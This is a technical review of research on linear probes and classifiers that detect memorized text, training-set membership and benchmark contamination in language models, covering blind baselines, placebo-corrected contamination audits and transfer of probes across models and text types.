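Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia 70M on a sentence containing a made-up launch code until the model gave its tokens an average probability of over 99%. They then applied a probe trained on the naturally memorized texts. It scored 0.500 at every depth except depth 1, where it scored 0.521. They conclude that text memorized quickly in fine-tuning leaves a different trace from text memorized in pretraining. The scores also suggest that the probe doesn't measure confidence, because a probe that did would probably have flagged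 such a predictable sentence.

The test paired the secret with a decoy that differed only in the final digits. With 24 openings for each, a probe that gives both sentences the same label gets 24 of 48 right, or 0.500, and 0.521 is 25 of 48. The scores therefore fit a probe that labeled both as memorized just as well as one that labeled both as novel, so they provide little evidence about confidence. They do show that the probe couldn't tell the secret from a near-copy, which is a limitation for anyone who wants to detect leaked passwords.

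### Removing the probe's direction

To check whether the model uses the sign of memorization that a probe has found, a researcher can delete it. Let ŵ be the probe's weights rescaled to length 1. The part of an activation *h* that lies along this direction is (h·ŵ)ŵ, and subtracting it gives

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

For the earlier example of a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the activation (1.2, 0.3) becomes (0.36, 0.72), and (0.1, 0.9) becomes (0.38, 0.76). In both cases w·h′ is zero, so the probe now gives both tokens the same probability, sigmoid(−0.5) ≈ 0.38. The part of each activation at right angles to ŵ stays the same.

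Rupa and Andy did this at depth 4 of Pythia 70M, where the gap on the seven texts was largest. The gap there fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the texts. Their average log-probability per token fell by between 0.053 and 0.116, compared with 0.025 for ordinary text. By depth 6, the gap had partly recovered, which suggests that later layers rebuilt some of what the deletion removed.

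A fall of 0.116 multiplies the typical probability of a token by about 0.89. This will rarely change the model's top choice, so greedy decoding should still mostly recite the text. Over 50 tokens, though, the chance of sampling the whole passage word for word falls by a factor of about 330. Slonski's similar intervention on Pythia 1B had a much larger effect, raising the loss on memorized texts to the level of novel ones.

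Rupa and Andy conclude that the direction the probe reads is separable from the mechanism that produces recitation. The experiment shows that a readable sign of memorization need not be its cause, and that this model can recite without this direction at this depth. But it doesn't rule out that the model uses the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why with a minimal example. Suppose two parts of a network, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting only one of them changes nothing, yet the output depends entirely on the two together.

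*Refit the Probe* (2026) found a similar problem in pretrained models. Deleting a probe's direction hurt the models' performance more than deleting any of 200 random directions with a similar amount of variation, but the information the probe had detected survived. To find out whether recitation depends on a memorization signal, a researcher would therefore have to train a new probe after each deletion and keep deleting until no probe could find the signal.

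The choice of direction matters too, because a probe's weights show which differences best separate two classes, and the model may not use those differences to produce its next word. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the activations of a model that answered "True" or "False" into many separate features. It compared features that aligned closely with a probe's direction with others that also had a strong influence on the answer, judged by how much a small change in each feature would affect the output. Deleting the second group flipped the answer far more often than deleting an equal number from the first, although the first group had a larger effect on the probe's reading (0.24 compared with 0.05).

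A probe can also keep classifying text as memorized after the model has stopped reciting it. In the tiny model, Rupa and Andy used MEMIT, a method that edits the weights holding a stored association, to cut the probability of reciting the memorized strings from 0.978 to less than 0.0001. The probe's accuracy stayed at 1.000, so if it had been used to detect recitation in progress, it would have raised a false alarm on all of these texts.

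### Accuracy below one half

A probe can have very low accuracy and still detect a signal. If it classifies only 5% of balanced examples correctly, reversing all its answers would make it 95% accurate, so it still separates the two classes well but swaps their labels.

One remedy is to report the larger of the accuracy and its complement:

corrected accuracy = max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

This removes the false reassurance but raises a useless probe's average score. If a probe guesses on seven texts, it will always get at least four right or at least four wrong. The larger of the right and wrong counts averages 4.6, so the corrected accuracy averages 0.656 instead of 0.5. With 30 texts, the average is 0.572.

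Rupa and Andy use uncorrected accuracies for the gap in their small sets because the correction would add the most noise to the baseline there. For the 30 Pile documents, they correct both terms. On those documents, randomly shuffled labels gave a corrected accuracy of 0.556, and the real labels gave 0.965, 10.5 standard deviations higher.

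## Probes for training-set membership and the problem of unequal text sets

A membership probe applies the same kind of classifier to the same activations as a memorization probe, but it is trained to predict whether a text was in the training data at all. The signal is weaker, because most texts appear only once or a few times in training and the model can't reproduce them. This makes it easier to see how much of a probe's score comes from the choice of texts. Membership labels are also more reliable than memorization labels, since anyone with the training data can look them up. Bad labels are therefore a less likely explanation for a surprisingly high score.

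### A probe trained on a fine-tuned copy

Many companies keep their training data secret, so a researcher may have no confirmed members to train a probe on. In 2024, Liu and colleagues created their own. They collected texts the model couldn't have seen, which were either published after its release or written by ChatGPT for the purpose. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on a random half of these texts, making that half the members. Then they trained a linear probe to tell the two halves apart from the copy's last-token activations, and applied the probe to the original model.

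They tested the probe on two benchmarks. In WikiMIA, the members are snippets from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-members come from pages after the start of 2023. In ArxivMIA, the members are abstracts from the RedPajama training set, and the non-members are abstracts from 2024 onward. The probe reached an AUC of 0.698 on WikiMIA with Pythia 2.8B, compared with 0.655 for the best of six methods based on the model's output. On ArxivMIA it reached 0.603 with OpenLLaMA 13B, compared with 0.559.

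Liu and colleagues also tested a model that Yonatan Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated by adding benchmark questions to its pretraining data. The members and non-members came from the same benchmarks, and the AUC dropped to 0.540 on a benchmark whose member questions the model had seen once and 0.519 on another whose member questions it had seen twice. If each test set had about 800 questions per class, as their usual split would give, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.014. So the 0.540 is probably better than guessing, though too low to be useful, and the 0.519 could easily be luck.

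Some of the drop may reflect weaker memory, since Wikipedia events probably appear more often in training data than these questions did. Dates are the more worrying explanation. Liu and colleagues assigned the probe's training examples to the two classes at random, so the probe can't have learned about dates from them, but dates can still affect the test. A page about a 2023 event won't look familiar to a model trained in 2022, but a page about a 2014 news event will, even if that exact page was never in the training data, because many other sources in the data mention the same people and places.

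WikiMIA seems to be easy for almost any probe of this kind. With TinyLLaMA, a probe trained on research abstracts scored 0.732 on WikiMIA but only 0.571 on abstracts. A probe trained on Wikipedia text scored only slightly higher on WikiMIA, at 0.743.

### Classifiers that never use the model

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured how easy such benchmarks are using "blind" classifiers, which judge the text without running the language model. One labels a snippet a member if the latest date in it is before 2023. Another learns from 80% of the texts which words are more common in members, and is tested on the rest.

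On WikiMIA, the date rule caught 52.3% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. The word classifier caught 94.7%. The best published method that used a language model caught 43.2%. Das and colleagues found the same pattern on all eight benchmarks they tested, including these:

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published method | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
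| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Project Gutenberg | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv, February vs. March 2023 | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Matching the dates doesn't always help. The Gutenberg benchmark contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but volunteers added the non-members to the website after the standard preface had changed. For example, a link that ended in ".htm" in older files ended in ".html" in newer ones. When Das and colleagues used only the text of the books, their classifier still identified 16.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

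Even papers from consecutive months can differ in their wording. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference with a March deadline. These differences have only a small effect on the score, which is 2.7%, compared with 1% for guessing.

BookMIA has a problem like the one in ISACL, where excerpts from the same novels appeared in both training and testing. When Das and colleagues put all of each author's excerpts in either the training or the test set, the blind AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803. Recognizing authors and characters therefore explained part of the score, but the classifier could still tell older books from newer ones by other features.

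If a blind classifier, which has no access to the model, outscores a method that does, the method's score alone is not evidence that the model remembers anything. The method could still detect some real membership and score lower than a simple word count, so the blind classifier's success doesn't prove that the method relied on dates.

### One probe for every layer

In *LUMIA*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024) trained probes directly on texts from the benchmark, without the fine-tuned copy. They averaged each text's activations over all tokens and trained a separate probe at every layer. They call the probes linear but implement them as small neural networks.

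This gives a probe much more opportunity to learn about dates than Liu and colleagues' design did, because the same date gap appears in its training and test examples. The AUC on WikiMIA rose to 0.99. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues list Das and colleagues' blind classifier at 0.987 on the same benchmark, so a near-perfect score is possible without a membership signal.

Their probes beat the blind classifier by more on some other benchmarks, such as 0.93 to 0.80 on Wikipedia articles from before and after the Pile's collection. This still isn't good evidence of membership. A language model's activations capture a text's topic and style much better than word counts do, so a probe on them should also be better at predicting the text's date. A fairer baseline would be a probe on another model trained on neither set.

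Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues were aware of the problem and analyzed date-split benchmarks separately from MIMIR, a benchmark that takes both members and non-members from the Pile. MIMIR limits how many short word sequences a non-member may share with the training data. This removes near-copies of members, but a strict limit also leaves non-members that look unusual. For the PubMed texts and Pythia 12B, the best probe's AUC was 0.58 when non-members could share up to 80% of their 13-token sequences with the training data, and 0.98 when they could share only 20% of their 7-token sequences. Both tests used the same model, so the difference came almost entirely from the choice of non-members.

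Even the scores near 0.58 are probably a little too high, because Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report the best layer for each benchmark, and that layer may have scored highest partly by chance. With about 200 test texts per class, a single layer's AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 in one run. They averaged three runs, which reduces this bias.

In the Pythia models, AUC on the date-split benchmarks had peaked by layers 3 to 5. On MIMIR it peaked around layer 10 and again between layers 15 and 18. This fits Slonski's finding that early layers respond to the kind of text, and suggests that the date-split scores depend on topic and vocabulary. But the pattern may be specific to Pythia, since AUC in the GPT-Neo models was highest in deeper layers on both kinds of benchmark.

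Later work has adopted the blind classifier as a control. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) counts a probe as informative only if it beats a classifier based on word frequencies and simple text statistics, and a probe trained on shuffled labels stays at chance. On a harder version of WikiMIA, its probe reached an AUC of 0.78 around layer 20, well above the blind classifier. This is better evidence than LUMIA's 0.99, but it is open to the same objection, that the activations may describe the text better than word frequencies do.

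### Contamination detection from digit probabilities

*MemLens* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for contaminated math problems using token probabilities from each layer. At the point where the model starts its answer, the method converts each layer's residual stream into next-token probabilities and keeps only those for the ten digits. A small network then classifies the problem as contaminated or clean based on how these probabilities change across layers. One digit tended to become dominant within the first ten layers on contaminated problems, but later on clean ones.

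For Qwen2.5 7B, the detector flagged 95.6% of contaminated problems and 5.6% of clean ones. But He and colleagues took the contaminated problems from older competitions and benchmarks, and included only those whose answers the model gave exactly. They took the clean problems from other sources, which they describe as newer than the model. The detector could therefore be responding to a problem's source, or to how easily the model solves it.

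Their second experiment avoids the difference in sources by testing the same problems before and after training. They fine-tuned a model on clean problems and ran the same detector on them again. The share it flagged rose from 2.2% to as much as 45.1%. Dates and wording can't explain the rise, since the problems hadn't changed. However, the fine-tuned model also answered 78.5% of them correctly, up from 17.8%, so a detector that only measured early confidence would probably show a similar increase. Running the detector on clean problems left out of the fine-tuning would help separate memory of particular problems from general confidence about math.

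### Three ways to get equal sets

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, makes equal text sets a precondition for using a probe at all. If the model had seen neither set, someone given only a text should be unable to do better than chance at guessing which set it came from. Statisticians call such sets exchangeable. Braun lists three ways to build them:

- Randomly divide one pool of texts before training, then add one half to the training data and withhold the other. The sets are exchangeable by design, but the researcher must control the training.
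- Commission new texts to match the old ones. GSM1k, for example, is a set of 1,000 arithmetic problems written to match an older benchmark, GSM8K, in human success rate, number of steps and size of the answers.
- Use a held-out part of the training corpus, such as the Pile's validation set. This works only if the corpus was divided fairly, and some parts of the Pile may differ by date.

The second and third methods need a blind classifier to check the result. Shuffling works well. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) shuffled documents from one source before assigning them to a fine-tuning set or a held-out set. In 48 checks, text-only classifiers had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.53.

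Another option is to use a model saved partway through training, with texts it has already been trained on as members and texts from later in the same data as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (2026) builds its benchmark from such models, and none of the existing methods it tested gave a statistically significant result. It notes that much stronger methods can succeed but require pretraining many extra models for comparison. Large models seem to retain a very faint trace of membership.

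### Reading before the answer and comparing layers

Braun aims to detect whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. The test compares whole sets of questions and doesn't classify individual ones. It uses activations from the end of each question, before the correct answer appears. If the activations also covered the answer, the probe might detect how well the model can answer the questions, and so separate the sets because one is easier. Even if the sets were equally difficult, the probe might only detect the higher benchmark score that contamination was supposed to explain.

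This rule helps, but it doesn't fully hide the model's ability. The model predicts the start of its answer from the activation at the last token of the question, so that activation may already contain a guess and some measure of confidence. The detector in MemLens depends on this.

An obvious statistic would be the probe's accuracy at its best layer minus the accuracy of a control classifier that uses only the text. Braun tested it on simulated activations with no memorization in them. The false-positive rate should have been 0.05, but it depended on the number of control features:

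| Control features | Control accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 0.03 |
| 400 | 0.609 | 0.53 |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 0.99 |

With more features and the same number of examples, the control classifier had more trouble identifying the useful features. Its accuracy fell, so the probe's advantage over it grew. A researcher who added controls to be careful would almost always detect contamination when there was none.

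Braun instead compares accuracies across layers. Let Aℓ be the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ, and give each layer a weight wℓ, with all the weights adding up to zero:

T = Σ wℓ Aℓ

For example, if three layers have accuracies of 0.60, 0.63 and 0.65 and weights of −1, 0 and 1, T is 0.05. Subtracting a control accuracy of 0.57 from each layer gives 0.03, 0.06 and 0.08, but T is still 0.05, so the size of the control doesn't affect it. The idea is that differences in wording are available from the start, while a memory can only appear after the model's layers have processed the text.

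But a probe's ability to use wording can also change with depth. In one simulation, this ability grew by 50% from the first layer to the last, and T gave a false positive 72% of the time. When this ability fell with depth, the test had no power to detect real memorization.

The solution is a placebo baseline, which serves the same purpose as Rupa and Andy's comparison between two sets of paraphrases. Braun takes texts that the model has supposedly never seen and divides them into two groups, choosing groups that differ in wording about as much as the sets under test. A probe trained to separate these groups has an accuracy of Pℓ at each layer, and none of it can come from memorization. Subtracting it gives

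T = Σ wℓ (Aℓ − Pℓ)

This brought the false-positive rate in the simulation back down from 72% to 5%. The method needs a reference set twice as large as the suspect set, because half of that set is used for the placebo. In one simulation, a placebo with half as many texts raised the false-positive rate from 6.7% to 21.7%.

To find out how large T could be by chance, Braun shuffles the labels, refits the probe and recalculates T many times. He calculates the p-value from the share of shuffles that give a T at least as large as the real one, using the same formula as Cooper and colleagues' comparison with controls. Refitting matters because a probe can fit its training examples well by chance. When Braun kept the fitted probe and only resampled the texts, the false positive rate reached 8.7%, compared with 2.0% to 2.5% for the shuffled test.

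Thousands of refits would normally take hours. Braun uses ridge regression, a linear method whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. The weights depend only on the activations, so the computer can calculate them once and reuse them for each shuffle, which then takes about a millisecond.

### No contamination in six audits, or in four more

Braun ran six audits on Pythia 160M and 410M. In the two that used WikiMIA, the text-only classifier was about 86% accurate, so the protocol gave no verdict, even though T was significantly above zero. In the four that compared the Pile's training and validation sets, the classifier was between 49% and 52% accurate, and T was slightly negative every time.

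The placebo was also necessary on real models. On WikiMIA, its accuracy varied across layers by 12.6 points in the larger model and 29.1 points in the smaller one, although the models had supposedly seen none of these texts. On the Pile, where the sets were well matched, it varied by only 2.7 to 3.9 points.

In LUMIA, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues' probe reached an AUC of 0.77 on GitHub files, even with MIMIR's looser overlap limit, while Braun found no signal on GitHub files from the Pile's own split. LUMIA used a much larger model, which may have memorized more. But MIMIR's filter, which removes non-members that resemble the training data, may also have made the member and non-member sets unequal.

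The strictest test again used the contaminated model from Oren and colleagues, who had added a random part of PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, to its training data. The rest of the benchmark therefore provided an exchangeable control. Braun tested versions with 7 and 50 copies of each question and gave the probe either the short question or the full record, which averages 44 words.

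| Copies | Text given to the probe | p-value | p-value with the placebo's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |

One result looked significant (p = 0.0075), but it came from the model that had seen fewer copies and depended entirely on the placebo correction. The placebo is an estimate that depends on how the reference texts are divided, but the original test treated it as exact. When Braun repeated the division with eight random seeds, the standard deviation of the correction was 1.31 times that of the shuffled results.

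Adding two independent sources of variation multiplies the standard deviation by

√(1 + 1.31²) ≈ 1.65

A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result about 2.43 standard deviations above the average. Dividing 2.43 by 1.65 gives 1.47, or a p-value of about 0.07. Braun's own calculation gives 0.0745, so the result is no longer significant.

Braun concludes that no audit showed contamination and that it is still an open question whether language models have a "familiarity direction", a direction in their activations that marks text they have seen before. In simulations, the test could usually detect a difference of one or two points of accuracy between the first layer and the best one. Results on real models varied more, so a signal there would have to be considerably larger to be detected.

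### What the null result means for recited text

The Pile audits suggest that a simple probe can't easily detect a text that a small model has seen about once. They provide little evidence about recitation, since most of what the Pythia models memorize appears at least six times in their training data.

The number of repetitions doesn't explain the null result on PIQA, however, because 7 and 50 copies are both more than six. If 50 copies left a strong, general mark of familiarity at the end of each question, Braun's test should have had a good chance of finding it. The result is therefore some evidence against a probe that recognizes any much-repeated text from its opening words.

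Braun's result is much weaker evidence against a probe for memorized tokens. Braun grouped the questions by whether the model had trained on them, not by whether it could recite them, and any that it couldn't recite would dilute the signal. The probe also read only one activation per question, before any recitation had begun. A token-level probe can read activations in the middle of a recited passage, where the model has more context to identify the passage and is already predicting the next stored word. Braun had good reason to avoid the answer, because a model can answer a question correctly without having seen it. But a probe meant to detect recitation needs to read how the model produces the stored words.

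The null result also doesn't validate the probes that do score well on recited text. Their memorized and novel sets need the same check with a blind classifier, and some, such as Slonski's large test set, would probably fail it.

Braun's standard is harder to apply to recitation than to membership. Suppose a researcher randomly adds half of a pool of passages to the training data and keeps only those the model learns to recite. The recited passages are no longer exchangeable with the withheld ones, because predictable text is easier to memorize. As a baseline, the researcher could train a second model on the same data without any of the pool, then train a probe on each model to separate the same two sets of passages. Differences in wording would help both probes, so any consistent advantage for the first model's probe would have to come from that model's training on the recited passages.

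## Transfer to other models and kinds of text

When researchers write that a memorization probe transfers to other models, they often mean that the same method works after they train a new probe for each model. A stronger claim is that a probe trained on one model works on another without retraining. Transfer can also mean that a probe trained on one kind of text, such as software licenses, works on another, such as novels. Rupa and Andy found a signal in three architectures and four kinds of text, but they trained a separate probe for each model, so their results don't show that a probe works on other models without retraining. Such a probe would be valuable because researchers could use it on a new model without first finding passages that model has memorized.

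### Why the same weights fail in another model

The most obvious obstacle to moving a probe between models is that their activations can differ in size. An activation has 512 numbers in Pythia 70M and 2,048 in Pythia 1B, so a probe for one has the wrong number of weights for the other.

Models of equal size also arrange their information differently. The earlier probe, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, gave the memorized token (1.2, 0.3) a total of 1.6 and the novel token (0.1, 0.9) a total of −1.2. If a second model holds the same information rotated by 90 degrees, the two activations become (−0.3, 1.2) and (−0.9, 0.1). The old probe gives these totals of −2.3 and −2.4, so it labels both tokens novel. Rotating the weights by the same angle, to (1, 2), restores the original totals.

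McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found such rotations between the activations of nine copies of Pythia 70M trained from different random starting weights. McCann used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them. A dictionary trained on one copy rebuilt another copy's activations less accurately than guessing the average activation every time. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two copies, the dictionary worked almost as well on the second copy as on the first. This is good evidence that the copies hold similar information, but losing a direction that accounts for little of the total variation would barely affect the reconstruction, and a memorization probe might rely on such a direction.

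Individual neurons are also hard to match between models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small on 5 million tokens. It counted a neuron as universal if its correlation with its best match in another copy exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5. At the last checkpoint tested, 5.7% of neurons qualified, or 11.3% when the threshold was lowered to 0.4. An earlier study, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), found 1% to 5%. Neuron 1857, which supplied Slonski's labels, may therefore have no counterpart even in a separately trained copy of Pythia 1B, and a researcher would have to repeat the search.

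### Carrying a probe through a learned map

A researcher can try to translate between two models by running both on the same texts and fitting a linear map from the activations of model B to those of model A:

h_A ≈ M h_B + c

Here M is a grid of numbers and c is a fixed vector. Substituting this into the total for A's probe gives

w·h_A + b ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + (w·c + b)

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The vector Mᵀw has one weight for each number in B's activation, so it is a ready-made probe for B. Fitting M requires no labels.

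Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, carried probes between every pairing of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using 12,800 neutral texts to fit each map. The probes detected whether a statement is true or whether a review is positive. The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the AUC above chance that the target model's own probes reached. For example, if a model's own probe has an AUC of 0.97, a carried probe that keeps 85% of the advantage over 0.5 has an AUC of about 0.90. AUC compresses differences near 1, and on a scale that corrects for this, the carried probes kept only 65% to 79%.

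Other maps have given mixed results:

- Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, applied probes from Pythia 70M to mapped activations from Pythia 160M. Averaged over eight classification tasks, their accuracy was similar to that of probes trained on the larger model.
- Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, carried over a probe for false answers between seven models and reached average AUCs of 0.66 to 0.69. Their map worked best when it combined several layers of one model to imitate each layer of the other.
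- *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that a probe for important reasoning steps lost accuracy on another model's mapped activations, though less within one model family.

None of these tests concerned memorization, and a memorization probe is probably harder to transfer. Whether a passage is memorized depends on the model as well as the text, unlike whether a review is positive. Suppose model A has memorized a poem and model B hasn't. The map is fitted to turn B's activations into the ones A would have on the same text, so with a perfect map, A's probe would classify the poem as memorized, which is wrong for B. A linear map fitted on ordinary text is unlikely to be that good, since it would have to add information about the poem that only A has stored. A fair test would still need passages that only one of the two models has memorized.

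The closest existing test of transfer between models used Sadeghi and Becker's probe for questions a model can't answer. They labeled each question by whether any of six answers from the model was correct, so the labels differed between models. Probes transferred between models kept 89% to 96% of the AUC above chance. However, the models partly agreed on which questions they couldn't answer, so a probe could do well by detecting obscure subjects. A transferred memorization probe could likewise do well by detecting famous texts.

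Maps also lose detail. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts used to test the probes. When Chen, Merullo and their coauthors fed mapped activations from Pythia 70M into the later layers of Pythia 160M, the loss was 3.99, higher than that of either the larger model (3.14) or the smaller one (3.60) on its own. A map that preserves the tone of a review can still lose the exact next word, which recitation depends on.

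### One classifier for many models

The classifier in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, April 2026) detects whether a text was in a model's fine-tuning data. It uses only the model's output, so it avoids the problem of mismatched activations.

A small transformer with fewer than 500,000 parameters processes the whole sequence and predicts whether the text was in the fine-tuning data. Its input for each token is 154 numbers from the fine-tuned model and from the same model before fine-tuning. These include both models' losses, the scores they give to their 20 most likely and 20 least likely tokens, and the rank each gives to the correct token. The number of inputs per token is the same for every model, whatever the size of its activations or vocabulary.

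For each combination of a model and a dataset, Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 10,000 texts and held out another 10,000, so they could label each text as a member or non-member. Liu and colleagues similarly got labels for their activation probe from a fine-tuned copy, but Ilić and colleagues combined many models and datasets.

They tested whether this variety mattered by keeping the total at 18,000 training examples and changing only the number of combinations. In the table, "familiar" means other texts from the combinations used in training, and "new" means models and datasets not used in training. The last two columns give the share of members correctly identified when 1% of non-members are wrongly flagged.

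| Combinations | AUC, familiar | AUC, new | Members caught, familiar | Members caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.796 | 99.2% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 0.875 | 0.843 | 37.1% | 24.4% |
| 30 | 0.862 | 0.860 | 40.9% | 28.4% |

The classifier trained on one combination was nearly perfect on texts it hadn't seen, but it identified fewer than a fifth of members in new settings. Testing on ordinary held-out texts therefore didn't reveal the problem. Part of the gap may exist because the first combination was unusually easy, since the familiar and new tests use different models. The rise from 0.796 to 0.860 is more reliable evidence that training on varied combinations helps, because all three classifiers were tested in the same new settings.

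With 30 combinations and all 540,000 training examples, the average AUC on seven new transformers was 0.908. The AUC was higher on three models with other architectures: 0.963 on Mamba, 0.972 on RWKV and 0.936 on RecurrentGemma. Mamba and RWKV don't use standard attention, while RecurrentGemma uses some attention over nearby tokens. Ilić and colleagues conclude that memorization leaves the same signature across architectures.

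The signature may be fairly simple. A rule with no trained weights, which sums changes in probability where the fine-tuned model makes mistakes, reached 0.971 on RWKV, almost the same as the classifier. The loss alone reached 0.867 on Mamba but only 0.622 on the transformers, so Mamba may just have memorized its fine-tuning texts more strongly. The training method explains little of the difference. Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned the three other models but trained only a small set of added weights in many of the transformers, yet three fully fine-tuned transformers of comparable size still averaged only 0.914.

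An activation probe's near-perfect score on one model is little evidence of how well it would work on others. Slonski's 99.9% and the 100% that Zhang and colleagues reported for Llama 3.1 70B both come from tests on the model that supplied the training examples. A comparable experiment on activations would map several models into one shared space, train a single probe on all but one of them and test it on the last. A more complex probe wouldn't necessarily transfer worse. With 30 combinations, a linear classifier on the same output features had an AUC of 0.839 in new settings, while the small transformer reached 0.925.

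The experiment can't show that activations contain a shared sign of memorization, because the classifier doesn't use them as input. It also detects membership rather than memorization, and a model probably can't reproduce most texts that it was fine-tuned on three times. The classifier's most useful inputs were comparisons with the model before fine-tuning, which can't be made for text memorized during the original training. The classifier did worse on text that the earlier model had probably already learned. On Wikipedia articles, its AUC was 0.781 for Llama 2 7B and 0.796 for Pythia 6.9B.

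*Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (K, 2026) included some internal measurements in a similar classifier. The models were fine-tuned copies of one diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. The measurements included the length of the activation vector and its angle to the original model's vector. Rotating both vectors together changes neither measurement. A classifier trained on three stand-in models had an average AUC of 0.858 on other copies, compared with 0.878 for one trained with labels from the tested copy itself.

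However, most of the signal came from the loss, and all the copies shared one base model. Attention features alone reached only 0.525, which K takes as evidence that they don't transfer between kinds of text. But the stand-ins were trained on the same six kinds of text as the targets, and attention features added almost nothing even without transfer, so there may have been little signal to transfer.

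### From Wikipedia to code and email

A probe can also fail on the model it was trained on if the kind of text changes. Patel and Wang's probes were more robust to such changes than text classifiers were. Ilić and colleagues trained their classifier only on ordinary prose, and its average AUC on new models was 0.927 for prose and 0.865 for code.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied how recitation varies with the kind of text. They used GPT-Neo 125M and 4,047 Wikipedia passages from the Pile that the model could recite for 50 tokens after a 50-token prompt. They looked for circuits rather than training probes. A circuit is a small set of connections between the model's components that controls a particular behavior.

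Lasy and colleagues shortened each prompt until the model stopped reciting, which located the point where it leaves the memorized text. For example, after a sentence opening that calls Kim Woon-sung a South Korean fencer, the memorized text has a period, but the model continues with "who". They built one task around this choice between starting to recite and writing something else. In a second task, they added either the memorized token or the model's own choice to the prompt and compared what the model did next.

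The circuit for starting recitation had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the model's total, and the one for continuing it had 14. The larger circuit also controlled continuation, but the smaller one was much less effective at controlling the start. A probe trained only on tokens from the middle of recited passages might likewise miss the start of recitation.

Lasy and colleagues then tested both circuits on GitHub code, Enron emails and web pages from Common Crawl. To prevent recitation, they replaced the circuit's activations with ones from the branch where the model had diverged from the memorized text. To cause recitation, they did the reverse. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model's top choice was the memorized token.

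| | GitHub | Emails | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting, no change | 77.6 | 86.4 | 90.5 |
| Prevention, 14 connections | 10.2 | 20.5 | 4.5 |
| Prevention, 141 connections | 9.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Not reciting, no change | 9.9 | 19.6 | 5.2 |
| Causing, 14 connections | 31.5 | 22.8 | 23.8 |
| Causing, 141 connections | 50.0 | 51.5 | 47.4 |

Preventing recitation worked on all three kinds of text, but attempts to cause it succeeded at most about half the time. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms that prevent recitation carry over between kinds of text, while the mechanisms that cause it depend more on context.

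The second half of this conclusion seems too strong, because causing recitation was already harder on Wikipedia. There, the 141-connection circuit raised the share of memorized tokens from 13.3% to 68.9%, which is 66% of the way to the 97.4% that full recitation would have given. The same calculation gives 59% for GitHub, 48% for emails and 49% for Common Crawl, so most of the effect remains on other text. These tests also used only the continuation task, so they don't show whether the *start* of recitation works differently in code or email.

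Preventing recitation may carry over simply because recitation requires many steps to go right, and damaging any of them can stop it. On Common Crawl, the 14-connection intervention reduced memorized tokens to 4.5%, but the model chose the token expected on the other branch only 18% of the time, compared with 82% when it had left the stored text. In most cases it produced neither token, which looks more like damage than a switch to ordinary writing.

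These results come from one small model, and every kind of text tested was in the Pile. They suggest that the model uses some of the same mechanisms to recite prose, code and email, which a general probe could in principle detect. A direct test would be to train a probe on recited passages from all but one kind of text and test it on the kind left out, using many passages of each kind.
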